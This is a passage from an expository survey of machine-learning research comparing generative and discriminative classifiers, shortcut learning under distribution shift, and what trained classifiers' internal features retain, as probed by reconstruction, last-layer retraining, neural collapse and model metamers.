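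The argument for two causes depends on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much reading the question increased the log probability that Ovis assigned to the correct answer. The average increase was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but on VQA-RAD reading the question lowered the log probability by an average of 0.41. Mirages were still common on VQA-RAD, and another language model classified 98% of the questions involved as needing an image. The probes also worked best on this benchmark. The researchers infer that VQA-RAD mirages come mostly from spurious images, while mirages on the other benchmarks come from a mix of the two causes and so give the probes a less consistent signal.

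If this is right, separating the questions that need an image from those that do not should make the probes more accurate on the mixed benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues tried this and found no improvement. They suggested that the model may not need an image for some questions that seem to require one. Their evidence for false images is indirect, since nobody extracted such an image from the network or changed the network's activity to see whether the answer changed. A model that usually answers "no" to questions about abnormalities could also give the same answer with and without an X-ray. They describe the two causes as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational.

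*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that an earlier study never gave a model the wrong image. Its experiments used blank images, unrelated images, and wrong images from the same field, and trained models to decline to answer in all three cases. The failures that remained after training were mostly in cases where the right and wrong images were hard to tell apart.

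## Discriminative and generative classifiers trained on the same data

A generative classifier cannot ignore most of its input, because its training loss covers all of it. Researchers can test whether learning about the inputs leads to better labels by training a generative and a discriminative classifier on the same examples. The answer depends on how many examples there are and whether the test data come from the same source as the training data.

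### How fast each classifier learns

Ng and Jordan studied the case without a shift, using naive Bayes and logistic regression with two classes and n inputs. Both classifiers add up a contribution from each input and answer according to the sign of the total. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to predict the labels. Naive Bayes estimates how common each input value is within each class and computes

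score = log [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|Y=1) / P(xᵢ|Y=0)]

With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. The version that Ng and Jordan analysed finds the weighted sum with the lowest error, and the naive Bayes score is one of the candidates.

However, naive Bayes may approach its final error much sooner, though that error is higher. Logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to n in the worst case, while naive Bayes may need a number proportional only to log n. This is because naive Bayes estimates each probability separately, and the chance that one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples are enough to keep many more estimates accurate. By a standard bound, 50 × ln(80n) examples per class are enough to put all 2n estimates within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. That is about 450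 examples per class for 100 inputs and 680 for 10,000.

Even when each estimate is accurate, n small errors can add up to a large one and produce wrong answers, so the theorem needs further assumptions. Neither class can be very rare, and no input can take the same value almost always within a class. The true score must also rarely be close to zero relative to n. This last condition holds if the inputs are independent within each class and a fixed share of them carry information about the label, because the score then grows as fast as the accumulated error.

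The earlier problem with one useful input out of 100 does not meet this last condition. With 50 examples, naive Bayes would assign small accidental weights to the 99 useless inputs, and together these would reduce its accuracy from 95% to a little over 80%. With ten times as many examples, it would recover most of the lost accuracy. But with ten times as many useless inputs, it would again need about ten times as many examples, so it would lose its advantage in learning speed.

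Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 small data sets from a public repository, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better with few examples, and logistic regression caught up with or overtook it as the training set grew. They reported a few exceptions, mostly in sets that were probably too small for the crossover to appear. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extended the theory to more than two classes and found the same contrast between log n and n.

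### An objection to the two regimes

The pattern in which the generative classifier leads early and the discriminative classifier leads later became known as the "two regimes". Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, argued that this pattern is less reliable than it seems. They counted six exceptions among Ng and Jordan's 15 data sets, then repeated the experiments.

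For the eight data sets with continuous inputs, the generative classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points and gives both clouds the same shape. Ng and Jordan's version assumes that the inputs are independent within a class. Xue and Titterington found the two regimes in all eight data sets with this version, but in only six when they let the inputs be correlated. They found the two regimes in three of the seven data sets with discrete inputs.

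Some of the failures are weak evidence because the datasets are too small to show what happens with plentiful data. One of the discrete datasets has 24 examples, and another has 106 examples for 57 inputs, which logistic regression has to represent with 171 variables.

Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 data sets with two inputs each. When the data fitted the assumptions of discriminant analysis, discriminant analysis did best at every training size. When the data were heavily skewed, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative classifier learned faster. The simulations show that one cannot assume the two regimes will appear in a given problem, but they do not contradict the theorem, since n and log n hardly differ when n is 2.

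Xue and Titterington also argue that naive Bayes may learn quickly because it makes a strong independence assumption, which logistic regression does not make, rather than because it models the inputs. They cite a study in which logistic regression did better on small training sets and decision trees did better on large ones, although neither method is generative. A simple model may therefore learn faster whichever distribution it models.

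### Text classifiers built from transformers

Neural networks allow a fairer comparison, because the same design can serve both purposes. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on nine text data sets covering such tasks as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. All of them started from random weights. The researchers compared five ways of using the network:

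- An encoder reads the text and outputs a probability for each label. This is the ordinary discriminative classifier.
- An autoregressive model reads the label first and predicts the text one token at a time, which gives P(X|Y).
- A second autoregressive model has the label at the end, so it learns P(X) and then P(Y|X).
- A masked language model learns to fill in the 15% of tokens that the researchers hide. For classification, it fills in a hidden label.
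- A text diffusion model learns to restore texts with anything from a few tokens to all of them hidden, and also fills in the label.

They trained each at three sizes on seven amounts of data, from 128 examples to the full set, and repeated every run three times, for 2,835 runs in total. They scored the models by weighted F1, which combines how many examples of each class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

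The two regimes did not appear in the smallest networks, which had one layer. With little data, every method was close to random guessing, and with more data only the encoder kept improving. At six layers, the text diffusion model was best on small training sets and the encoder overtook it on large ones, which is consistent with the older theory. At 12 layers, the diffusion model and the autoregressive model with the label first beat the encoder when data were scarce, but their lead shrank as the training set grew.

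Learning to predict text seems to require a large enough network. A one-layer model that must predict every word has little capacity left for the label, whereas the encoder can use all of its capacity for it. This is consistent with work Kasa and colleagues cite, which found that training one network for several tasks succeeds more often when the network is large.

At 12 layers and with all the data, the masked language model was the best method, ahead of the encoder. Kasa and colleagues suggest that predicting hidden words serves as pretraining while the network is also learning the labels. If so, the result resembles Hinton's with handwritten digits. But the masked model never calculates the probability of a whole text, so its success is weak evidence for generative classifiers in the strict sense. Putting the label last worked better than putting it first when data were plentiful, but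 worse when they were scarce.

Modelling the text did not consistently protect a classifier against damaged inputs. Kasa and colleagues deleted or replaced random tokens in the test texts and recorded how much damage it took to reduce each 12-layer model's score by 10%. It took deleting 51% of the tokens for the encoder, 38% for the autoregressive model with the label first, and 54% for the diffusion model. With random replacements, the figures were 32%, 29% and 36%. The diffusion model was trained to restore damaged text, which may explain its lead. They did not test distribution shift, and random damage is different from a shortcut that stops working.

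### Classifying an image by removing noise

Li and colleagues did test it. Their expectation was that a generative classifier would still learn the shortcut, but could not stop there, because its loss also covers the core features. For images they used diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. During training, a program mixes an image with random noise, and the network estimates the noise from the mixture and the image's label. To classify a new image, Li and colleagues use the same network as follows:

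1. Mix the image with a random sample of noise, at a random strength.
2. Run the network once with each possible label and measure the squared difference between the noise it estimates and the noise that was added.
3. Repeat with further noise samples, average the errors for each label, and choose the label with the lowest average.

The method relies on the approximation

log P(x|y) ≈ constant − average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, y)‖²

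where ε is the added noise, xₜ the noisy image and ε̂ the network's estimate. A network that has learned what waterbirds look like should restore a picture of one more accurately when the label is "waterbird". The approximation is loose, since the training loss is a reweighted version of a bound on the log probability. As with naive Bayes, however, only the order of the labels has to be right.

For text, Li and colleagues used the label-first language model described earlier.

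### Accuracy after a shift

They trained both kinds of classifier on five data sets. Waterbirds and CelebA contain the bird and hair-colour tasks already described. Camelyon17 contains microscope slides of tissue, and its test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training slides. FMoW contains satellite images, and its test covers later years and the region where the model does worst. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and some of its groups combine toxicity with a mention of a particular demographic.

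The table compares standard discriminative training, the generative classifier, and the best result from three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts. One of these methods trains again with extra copies of the examples that a first model got wrong. The last three columns show accuracy in the worst group or the new hospital.

| | Standard, same source | Generative, same source | Standard, after shift | Best of three remedies, after shift | Generative, after shift |
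|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy after the shift on all five datasets. Li and colleagues chose every model's settings by its accuracy on data from the same source as the training data, so no method had the advantage of knowing which shortcut to avoid. But the generative classifier's lead varied widely. On CelebA, it beat the best remedy by half a point. On CivilComments, its accuracy was 8.1 points higher than that of standard training in the worst group but 10.8 points lower on ordinary test data, where it made more than twice as many errors.

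Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it for many trained models. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers fell on the same line as the discriminative ones, so they did better after the shift by about as much as their higher accuracy on ordinary test data would predict. On CelebA and CivilComments, they were above the line, meaning that a generative classifier did better after the shift than a discriminative one with the same ordinary accuracy. These two datasets are therefore better evidence that generative classifiers resist shortcuts in a special way than Waterbirds, even though Waterbirds shows the largest gain. The Camelyon17 results were too noisy to settle the question. The generative classifiers were also above the line on two further collections of photographs, where the test images show different subtypes of each category, though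 more clearly on one than the other.

Researchers can also study what an image generator has learned by looking at its samples. Li and colleagues generated faces from the same starting noise at successive stages of training on CelebA. Blond men, who are rare in the training images, became more probable as training went on, which suggests that the model's association between hair colour and sex weakened. However, samples are only indirect evidence about classification decisions, as the mixture construction showed.

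### Learning P(X) or learning P(X|Y)

An image generator differs from an ordinary image classifier in several ways, so the most interesting comparison uses text. Li and colleagues used three methods to train transformers with the same design and number of weights on CivilComments.

| What the model learned | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y\|X) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
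| P(X) and P(Y\|X) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| P(X\|Y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The model in the middle row predicted every word of the comment and then the label. Like the third model, it had to learn a distribution over comments, but it had almost the same accuracy as the model that learned only the label. Li and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that generative training helps by giving the network generally better features.

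This result suggests that a model will not necessarily use what it has learned about its inputs. The second model could become very good at predicting comments and still use a shortcut for the label, because the label prediction has its own loss and nothing ties it to the word predictions. In the third model, the label can affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the words, so every word contributes to the decision.

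The matched test also has a weakness, because part of its 26-point gap may come from a design that suits the generative task better. Its discriminative model scored 35.7% in the worst group, while the encoder that Li and colleagues used as their main baseline scored 53.3%. The generative classifier leads that encoder by 8.1 points and the best remedy by 3.3.

The drop in ordinary accuracy is also consistent with another explanation. When one class is much rarer than the other, a classifier can improve its accuracy on the worst group by predicting the rare class more often, while making more errors overall. The plots of many models are evidence against this explanation, since the generative classifiers did better on the worst group than discriminative ones with the same ordinary accuracy. A more direct test would adjust the discriminative model's cut-off until both models predicted the rare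 class equally often, and then compare their accuracy on each group.

The result also seems to conflict with Kasa and colleagues' study, where learning to predict words helped the masked language model. But the two studies measured different things. Kasa and colleagues report overall scores on data from the same source, and their model filled in missing words using the text on both sides. Neither study shows that predicting words helps when a shortcut fails.

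### Gradients that do not fade

Li and colleagues attribute the generative model's advantage to the training signal. They expected gradient starvation to affect the discriminative model but not the generative one. To check this, they measured the size of each CivilComments example's gradient during training and averaged it separately for the majority group and for a minority group, toxic comments about Black people.

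In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradients quickly fell towards zero, while the minority group's began high and eventually declined. In the generative classifier, the two groups had similar gradients throughout, and these grew slightly during training. A generative model can always make a particular comment a little more probable, so its loss on that example can always decrease further.

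These measurements fit the explanation but do not prove it on their own. A large gradient means the network is still changing, but it may mostly be learning grammar or common phrases unrelated to toxicity. In the matched test, the model that learned P(X) and P(Y|X) also had to predict every word, so its word loss should have kept producing gradients, yet its worst-group accuracy did not improve. Continued gradients probably help only when they change how the model relates the text to the label.

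### A reversal when the core feature is noisy

A small artificial problem shows when the generative approach should win. Li and colleagues gave each example a label y of +1 or −1 and three kinds of input:

core = y + noise with standard deviation σ

shortcut = B × y with probability 0.9, and −B × y otherwise

other inputs = noise unrelated to y

One experiment compared linear discriminant analysis with logistic regression, using 1,024 noise inputs and σ = 0.15. With so little noise, the core input alone is enough to classify practically every example correctly. The two methods had about the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but discriminant analysis was much more accurate where the shortcut was misleading. It gave the shortcut almost no weight with as few as 16 training examples. Logistic regression relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of training examples, and it also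 gave more weight to the noise inputs.

The formula for discriminant analysis shows why. If inputs are independent within a class, each input's weight is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. With B = 1 and enough data to know these values exactly, the core input has averages of 1 and −1 and a variance of 0.0225, so its weight is 2/0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut has averages of 0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 0.36, so its weight is 1.6/0.36, or about 4.4, which is too small for a misleading shortcut to change the score much.

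When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, discriminant analysis became worse than logistic regression, both on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut was misleading. In the formula, the core input's weight drops to 2/0.36, or 5.6, while the shortcut's stays at 4.4. The error rates below follow from these weights, again with B = 1 and unlimited data.

| Rule, with σ = 0.6 | Error, all examples | Error where the shortcut misleads |
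|---|---|---|
| Core input only | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Discriminant analysis | 3.8% | 37% |
| Best possible weights | 2.5% | 16% |

Using the shortcut is sensible on ordinary data, because the core input is now unreliable and the shortcut adds information that the core input lacks. But discriminant analysis gives the shortcut twice the weight it should. The right weight for a cue that is correct 90% of the time is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. The error arises because the method models an input with only two possible values as though it followed a bell curve. Logistic regression makes no such assumption and would approach the best weights with enough examples.

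Li and colleagues conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that vary little within a class. This helps if the core feature is the consistent one, as many researchers assume, but a generative classifier has no other way to identify it. A shortcut that was right 99.9% of the time in training would appear more consistent than a blurred or partly hidden animal.

Li and colleagues also varied the size of the shortcut and the strength of the noise inputs, using only 32 training examples. Discriminant analysis, the generative classifier, did better on both ordinary and shifted data when the noise was strong, because logistic regression used the noise to memorise examples, while logistic regression did better on both when the noise was weak. In between, logistic regression often did better on ordinary data and discriminant analysis did better after the shift, as on CelebA and CivilComments.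 The opposite combination almost never occurred. Li and colleagues used the classifiers' results to assign their five real data sets to these regions. Engineers cannot yet use the regions to choose a method, because nobody has a way to measure the strength of the shortcut and the noise in a set of photographs beforehand.

### Pretraining, size and cost

Li and colleagues trained their classifiers from scratch to keep differences in earlier training from affecting the comparison. Engineers who have only a few thousand photographs usually start with a network already trained on a large collection, which changes the baseline considerably. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies of 91.6% and 92.3% on Waterbirds for two discriminative methods that start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Both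 are well above the generative classifier's 79.4%. The comparison is uneven because the two methods also used labels identifying the pictures with unusual backgrounds, which Li and colleagues' classifier did not have. The results still show that a classifier can reduce the background's influence without learning to generate images.

Li and colleagues made one preliminary comparison of this kind, on CelebA. Pretraining improved the discriminative network but did not bring it close to the generative classifier's results after the shift. They did not report the same comparison for Waterbirds.

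The image classifiers also differed in size, with 395 million weights in the generator and 26 million in the smallest discriminative network, ResNet-50. Moving to the larger ResNet-152 did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. This makes size an unlikely explanation, though even ResNet-152 has only about 60 million weights. The text experiments are more convincing because the generative classifier was the smaller model, with 42 million weights to the encoder's 67 million. On Camelyon17, one generative classifier also did significantly better at the new hospital than another 5.5 times its size.

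The image generator also relied on some pretraining, because it worked on images compressed by a network that had been trained on other pictures. Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple compression method fitted only to each training set. Accuracy at the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, and CelebA also improved, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. They conclude that the pretrained part has no consistent effect. On Waterbirds, though, it accounts for about 18 of the 47 points gained over standard training, and the remaining 29 are still a large improvement.

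Generative classifiers take a lot of computation to use. With two labels and 100 noise samples, the diffusion classifier runs its network 200 times for each picture, while an ordinary classifier runs once. The number of runs grows with the number of labels, and Li and colleagues say the method currently needs too much computation to be practical. The text classifier needs only one run per label.

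Independent evidence on shortcuts is limited. Kasa and colleagues cite two works as finding that generative classifiers tend to avoid shortcuts, one by Li and colleagues and the other an initial study of synthetic brain images by Stanley, Forkert and Wilms (2025). Synthetic images let researchers control the shortcut exactly, but results from them still need confirmation on real scans.

### High probabilities for unfamiliar images

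Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that several kinds of image model trained to learn P(X) failed to detect inputs unlike their training data. Models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothing.

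A highly probable input is not necessarily typical. Consider 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin. Its negative log probability is 152 bits, compared with 469 bits for a sequence of 900 heads and 100 tails. Sequences with about 900 heads still make up nearly everything the coin produces because there are so many of them, although each one is far less probable than 1,000 heads.

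Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation for images. The pixel values in the house-number photographs have a similar average to those in CIFAR-10 but vary less, so they fall near the centre of the distribution the model has learned. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2020) found that these models generally give higher probabilities to simpler images, measured by how far a standard program can compress them. Correcting for this made the probabilities much better at detecting foreign images. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that normalizing flows, one type of these models, mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in photographs of very different things.

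A bonus for simple images matters less for choosing between labels than for detecting images unlike the training data. A generative classifier compares the probability of the same picture under each label, so any bonus that is equal for all labels cancels out. But the label accounts for very little of the information in a picture. At three bits per colour value, a 32-by-32 picture takes about 9,200 bits to describe, while knowing which of ten classes it belongs to can save at most 3.3 bits on average. A model can therefore improve its probabilities a great deal by learning about edges and smooth surfaces, without getting any better at telling a cat from a dog. If it is shown a house number, it will still choose one of the ten classes, and it may give the picture a higher probability than it gives most pictures of cats.

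## What a trained classifier's internal features retain about its inputs

A discriminative classifier only has to predict a label, but its internal features may record much more about the picture. To examine these features, researchers train small models called probes to read a property such as position from them, reconstruct the picture from them, retrain only the network's last layer, or search for different pictures that produce the same features. Some results suggest that classifiers keep a great deal of information about the picture, while others suggest that they discard most of it.

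### Reading a property with a linear probe

Researchers keep the network's weights fixed while they train a probe to predict a property of the input from a layer's features. A linear probe can only multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Without this restriction, a powerful probe could compute the property itself from very raw features, and its success would reveal little about the network.

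Suppose one feature equals an object's position plus its size, and another equals its position minus its size. Neither feature alone gives the position or the size, but half their sum is the position and half their difference is the size. A linear probe learns such combinations from examples.

Neuroscientists used probes to compare a classifier with the visual system of macaque monkeys. They made 5,760 pictures by placing 64 three-dimensional objects, including boats, chairs and faces, on unrelated background photographs, and varied each object's position, size and angle at random. The network had learned only to name ImageNet categories, but linear probes could still read position, size and angle from its features. The highest hidden layer gave the best results on every task, which suggests that the network did not gradually remove information irrelevant to the category, such as position.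 In the monkeys' brains, too, position and size were easier to read from a high visual area than from an earlier one.

A network's features may depend less on its training task than one would expect. *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024) reports that networks trained to estimate spatial properties, such as an object's position and pose, also developed features resembling activity in the brain's ventral stream.

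A network with random weights retains a lot of information about its inputs, so a successful probe does not prove that training produced the information it finds. For example, an untrained layer might take an input of 100 numbers and have 400 units, each of which computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. About half of the units will have positive outputs, and each of those gives one linear equation. That makes about 200 equations for 100 unknowns, so anyone who knows the weights can recover the input exactly from the outputs.

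Researchers therefore compare trained networks with untrained ones. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* makes this comparison with an untrained ResNet-50, using two measures. Invariance is how little the features change when a property of the scene changes. Factorisation is how far different properties affect the features in perpendicular directions, as position and size do in the example above. Every trained network was more factorised than the untrained one. Training also increased invariance to background and lighting, but not to the object's pose or the viewpoint. Lighting and pose are equally irrelevant to whether something is a chair, so training evidently did not remove information simply because it was irrelevant to the label.

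### Reconstructing the picture

Probes can find only the properties that a researcher thought to look for. Reconstructing the input from the features is more open-ended. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained networks called decoders to turn a classifier's features back into the original picture. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones.

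The decoder minimises the squared difference between its output and the original. Its best answer is therefore the average of all natural pictures that could have produced the features:

best reconstruction = average of X, given the features

If half of the photographs that share a set of features showed a red car and half showed the same car in blue, the best reconstruction from those features would be a purple car. Blurred or muddy areas in a reconstruction therefore indicate details that the features don't determine.

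When Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images from AlexNet's convolutional layers, the results looked very similar to the originals, though those from higher layers lost fine detail. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but they could still recover the colours and the rough positions of large objects from the final class probabilities. Most of this information came from the small probabilities of classes the network had not predicted. Setting the five largest of the 1,000 final scores to zero changed the reconstruction little. Accuracy depends on which score is largest, so it measures almost none of this information.

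To estimate how much information the classifier had lost, they also trained versions in which AlexNet's own weights could change to help the decoder. These networks had the same number of features in each layer but allowed much better reconstructions from the higher layers. The original AlexNet therefore had room to store more of the picture, and training it to predict labels had led it to discard some of that information.

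A good reconstruction may depend partly on what the decoder has learned about photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in an image, which they computed from grey pictures. Their decoder produced colour pictures and often got the colours of sky, sea, grass and trees right. The features contained no colour, but the decoder had learned what colour such things usually are. It sometimes got other colours wrong. If a decoder produces a brown cow on green grass from a classifier's features, those colours could also come from the decoder's training.

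Their test with an apple is harder to explain this way. They changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make it green or blue, and the decoder recovered the colour from AlexNet's final scores. A decoder that only knew what apples usually look like would not produce a blue one.

Another method inverts features without training a decoder. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), by Mahendran and Vedaldi, adjusts a new image until its features match those of the original picture, with a penalty for images that look unnatural. The convolutional layers kept photographically faithful information about the picture, but it became fuzzier with depth. An abstract pattern that belonged to none of the ImageNet classes left recognisable traces in every layer, so the network recorded more than what distinguishes its categories. Mahendran and Vedaldi extended the method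 in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015) and again found photographically accurate information in several layers.

Dosovitskiy and Brox pointed out that these reconstructions were sharper than theirs but lost colour and position entirely in the higher layers. The two results are compatible because the decoder estimates what a typical photograph with those features looks like, whereas the search accepts any image whose features match. If nearly all real photographs with certain features have a blue sky, a decoder can infer the blue, even if an image with a green sky could have the same features. How much the features reveal about a picture therefore depends on which pictures are considered possible.

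### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of most classifiers is a linear model, which gives each feature a weight for each class and adds up the results. A network might rely on backgrounds because its features describe only backgrounds, or because the last layer gives the other features too little weight.

Suppose a bird classifier has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer computes bird + 3 × background, a landbird over water gets a score of −1 + 3 = 2, and the classifier wrongly answers "waterbird". With the same features but weights of 3 and 0.5, the score is −2.5, and the classifier correctly answers "landbird".

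Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether real networks are like this. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, a dataset in which only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird against the less usual background. They then tested each network, with the same weights, on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

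| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network trained on Waterbirds images without any mismatched backgrounds misclassified most of the worst group when the background was visible, but classified the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. Its features clearly distinguished the two kinds of bird, but it may have acquired them before training on Waterbirds, because the researchers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

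They therefore trained other networks from scratch on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. The harder picture always determined the label, and the digit matched that label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, the networks relied on the digit alone and scored 0% on images where the two parts disagreed. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the features from the final convolutional layer, using data in which the digit no longer predicted the label. When the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, the probe predicted the label with high accuracy, even for networks trained at 100%. Those networks had learned the difference between a coat and a dress but did not use it, so a probe can find information that a classifier does not use for its answers.

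The probe did much worse in the case Shah and colleagues had studied, where each image showed a car or truck under a digit that always matched the vehicle. When the digit matched 99% of the time, the probe was nearly as accurate as a network trained on cars and trucks alone, so a few exceptions were enough to make the network learn to tell cars from trucks. A linear probe may do poorly because the information is missing or because it is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. But Kirichenko and colleagues accept that networks sometimes fail to represent a predictive feature, as Hermann and Lampinen had found with other artificial data.

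Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out examples in which every group is equally common.

They repeated the third step with ten random balanced sets and averaged the weights. Besides Waterbirds and the hair-colour task in CelebA, they used two text data sets: MultiNLI, where words such as "no" are the shortcut for predicting contradiction, and CivilComments. All the networks were pretrained.

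| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These worst-group scores are close to those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels for every training example, so the features were not the main obstacle on these data sets. Average accuracy fell, as expected when a classifier gives less weight to a cue that is usually right. The method also needs someone to identify the shortcut and collect balanced examples. The network's features contained information about both the bird and the background, but the original training did not identify which was the core feature.

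Retraining the last layer has less effect on the preference for texture that Geirhos and colleagues reported. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of pictures where the two conflicted. Training a new last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0% but reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the altered pictures raised the shape figure to 81.4%, so retraining the last layer alone produced about a fifth of that increase.

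In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can improve the worst-group score, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. A higher worst-group score therefore does not prove that the new last layer uses only core features.

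### Variation that disappears within a class

The strongest evidence that classifiers discard information comes from networks that engineers continue to train after they have stopped making errors on the training data. Cross-entropy is still above zero at that point, so the weights go on changing. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase in 480 networks, covering three designs and seven image collections. They described a pattern called neural collapse, which has four parts:

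- The last-layer features of all training pictures in a class converge to the average for that class.
- The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The last layer's weights for each class come to point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest to the picture's features.

With C classes, the angle between any two class averages approaches the value given by

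cosine of the angle = −1 / (C − 1)

Two classes end up in opposite directions, three at 120 degrees to each other, and ten at about 96 degrees. This is the widest equal spacing possible. Because the spacing is equal, the cat class ends up as far from the dog class as from the lorry class.

If the collapse were complete, all training pictures of cows would have the same features in the last layer, so those features would retain nothing about the animal's position, size or colour. With ten equally common classes, the features would carry 3.3 bits of information, the same as the label.

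Real networks only approach this limit. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual and begins before the network reaches zero training errors. Even a small amount of variation can carry a lot of information. Suppose a feature equals 5 + 0.001 × position for every cow, where position runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. The feature stays between 4.999 and 5.001, which looks like nearly total collapse, but subtracting 5 and multiplying by 1,000 gives the exact position. The information disappears only when the variation is smaller than the rounding or noise in the features. This may partly explain why Dosovitskiy and Brox could recover colour from very small class probabilities.

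Papyan and colleagues also measured the features of training pictures, and the pattern may not hold for new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed for training pictures but not for test pictures. This difference might explain why Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by retraining the last layer on held-out data than on the original training data. If the features of a training picture already match its label closely, they are a poor guide to which features will help classify a new picture.

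Researchers disagree about whether collapse is useful. Papyan and colleagues found that as collapse progressed, networks became more accurate on new images and more resistant to small adversarial changes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* describes several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse results, both on new data from the same source and when the network was reused for another task. Worse results on other tasks would make sense, since features that record only the original classes are of little use for anything else. A recent survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), still calls collapse "often beneficial" and notes that later work has examined how it depends on network size, the loss function and the training method.

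### Different pictures with the same features

Another way to find out what a network has discarded is to construct two inputs that differ greatly but produce the same features. In psychology, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to a person. For example, a screen can match the yellow of a lemon by mixing red and green light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers for networks instead of people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023).

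The researchers recorded a network's features for a photograph at one layer. Then they started from an image of random noise and repeatedly changed its pixels to bring its features closer to the photograph's, keeping the network's weights fixed. They accepted the result only if its features matched the photograph's far better than the features of two randomly chosen pictures match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Two inputs that match at one layer also match at every later layer, because each layer's only input is the previous layer's output.

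People then sorted these images into 16 categories. The researchers tested ten vision networks, five with 22 people and five with 21. People could recognise images matched at early layers, but their accuracy on images matched at the last layers was close to the 6% expected from guessing, and many of those images looked like noise. The result was similar for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, where audio matched at late layers sounded like noise.

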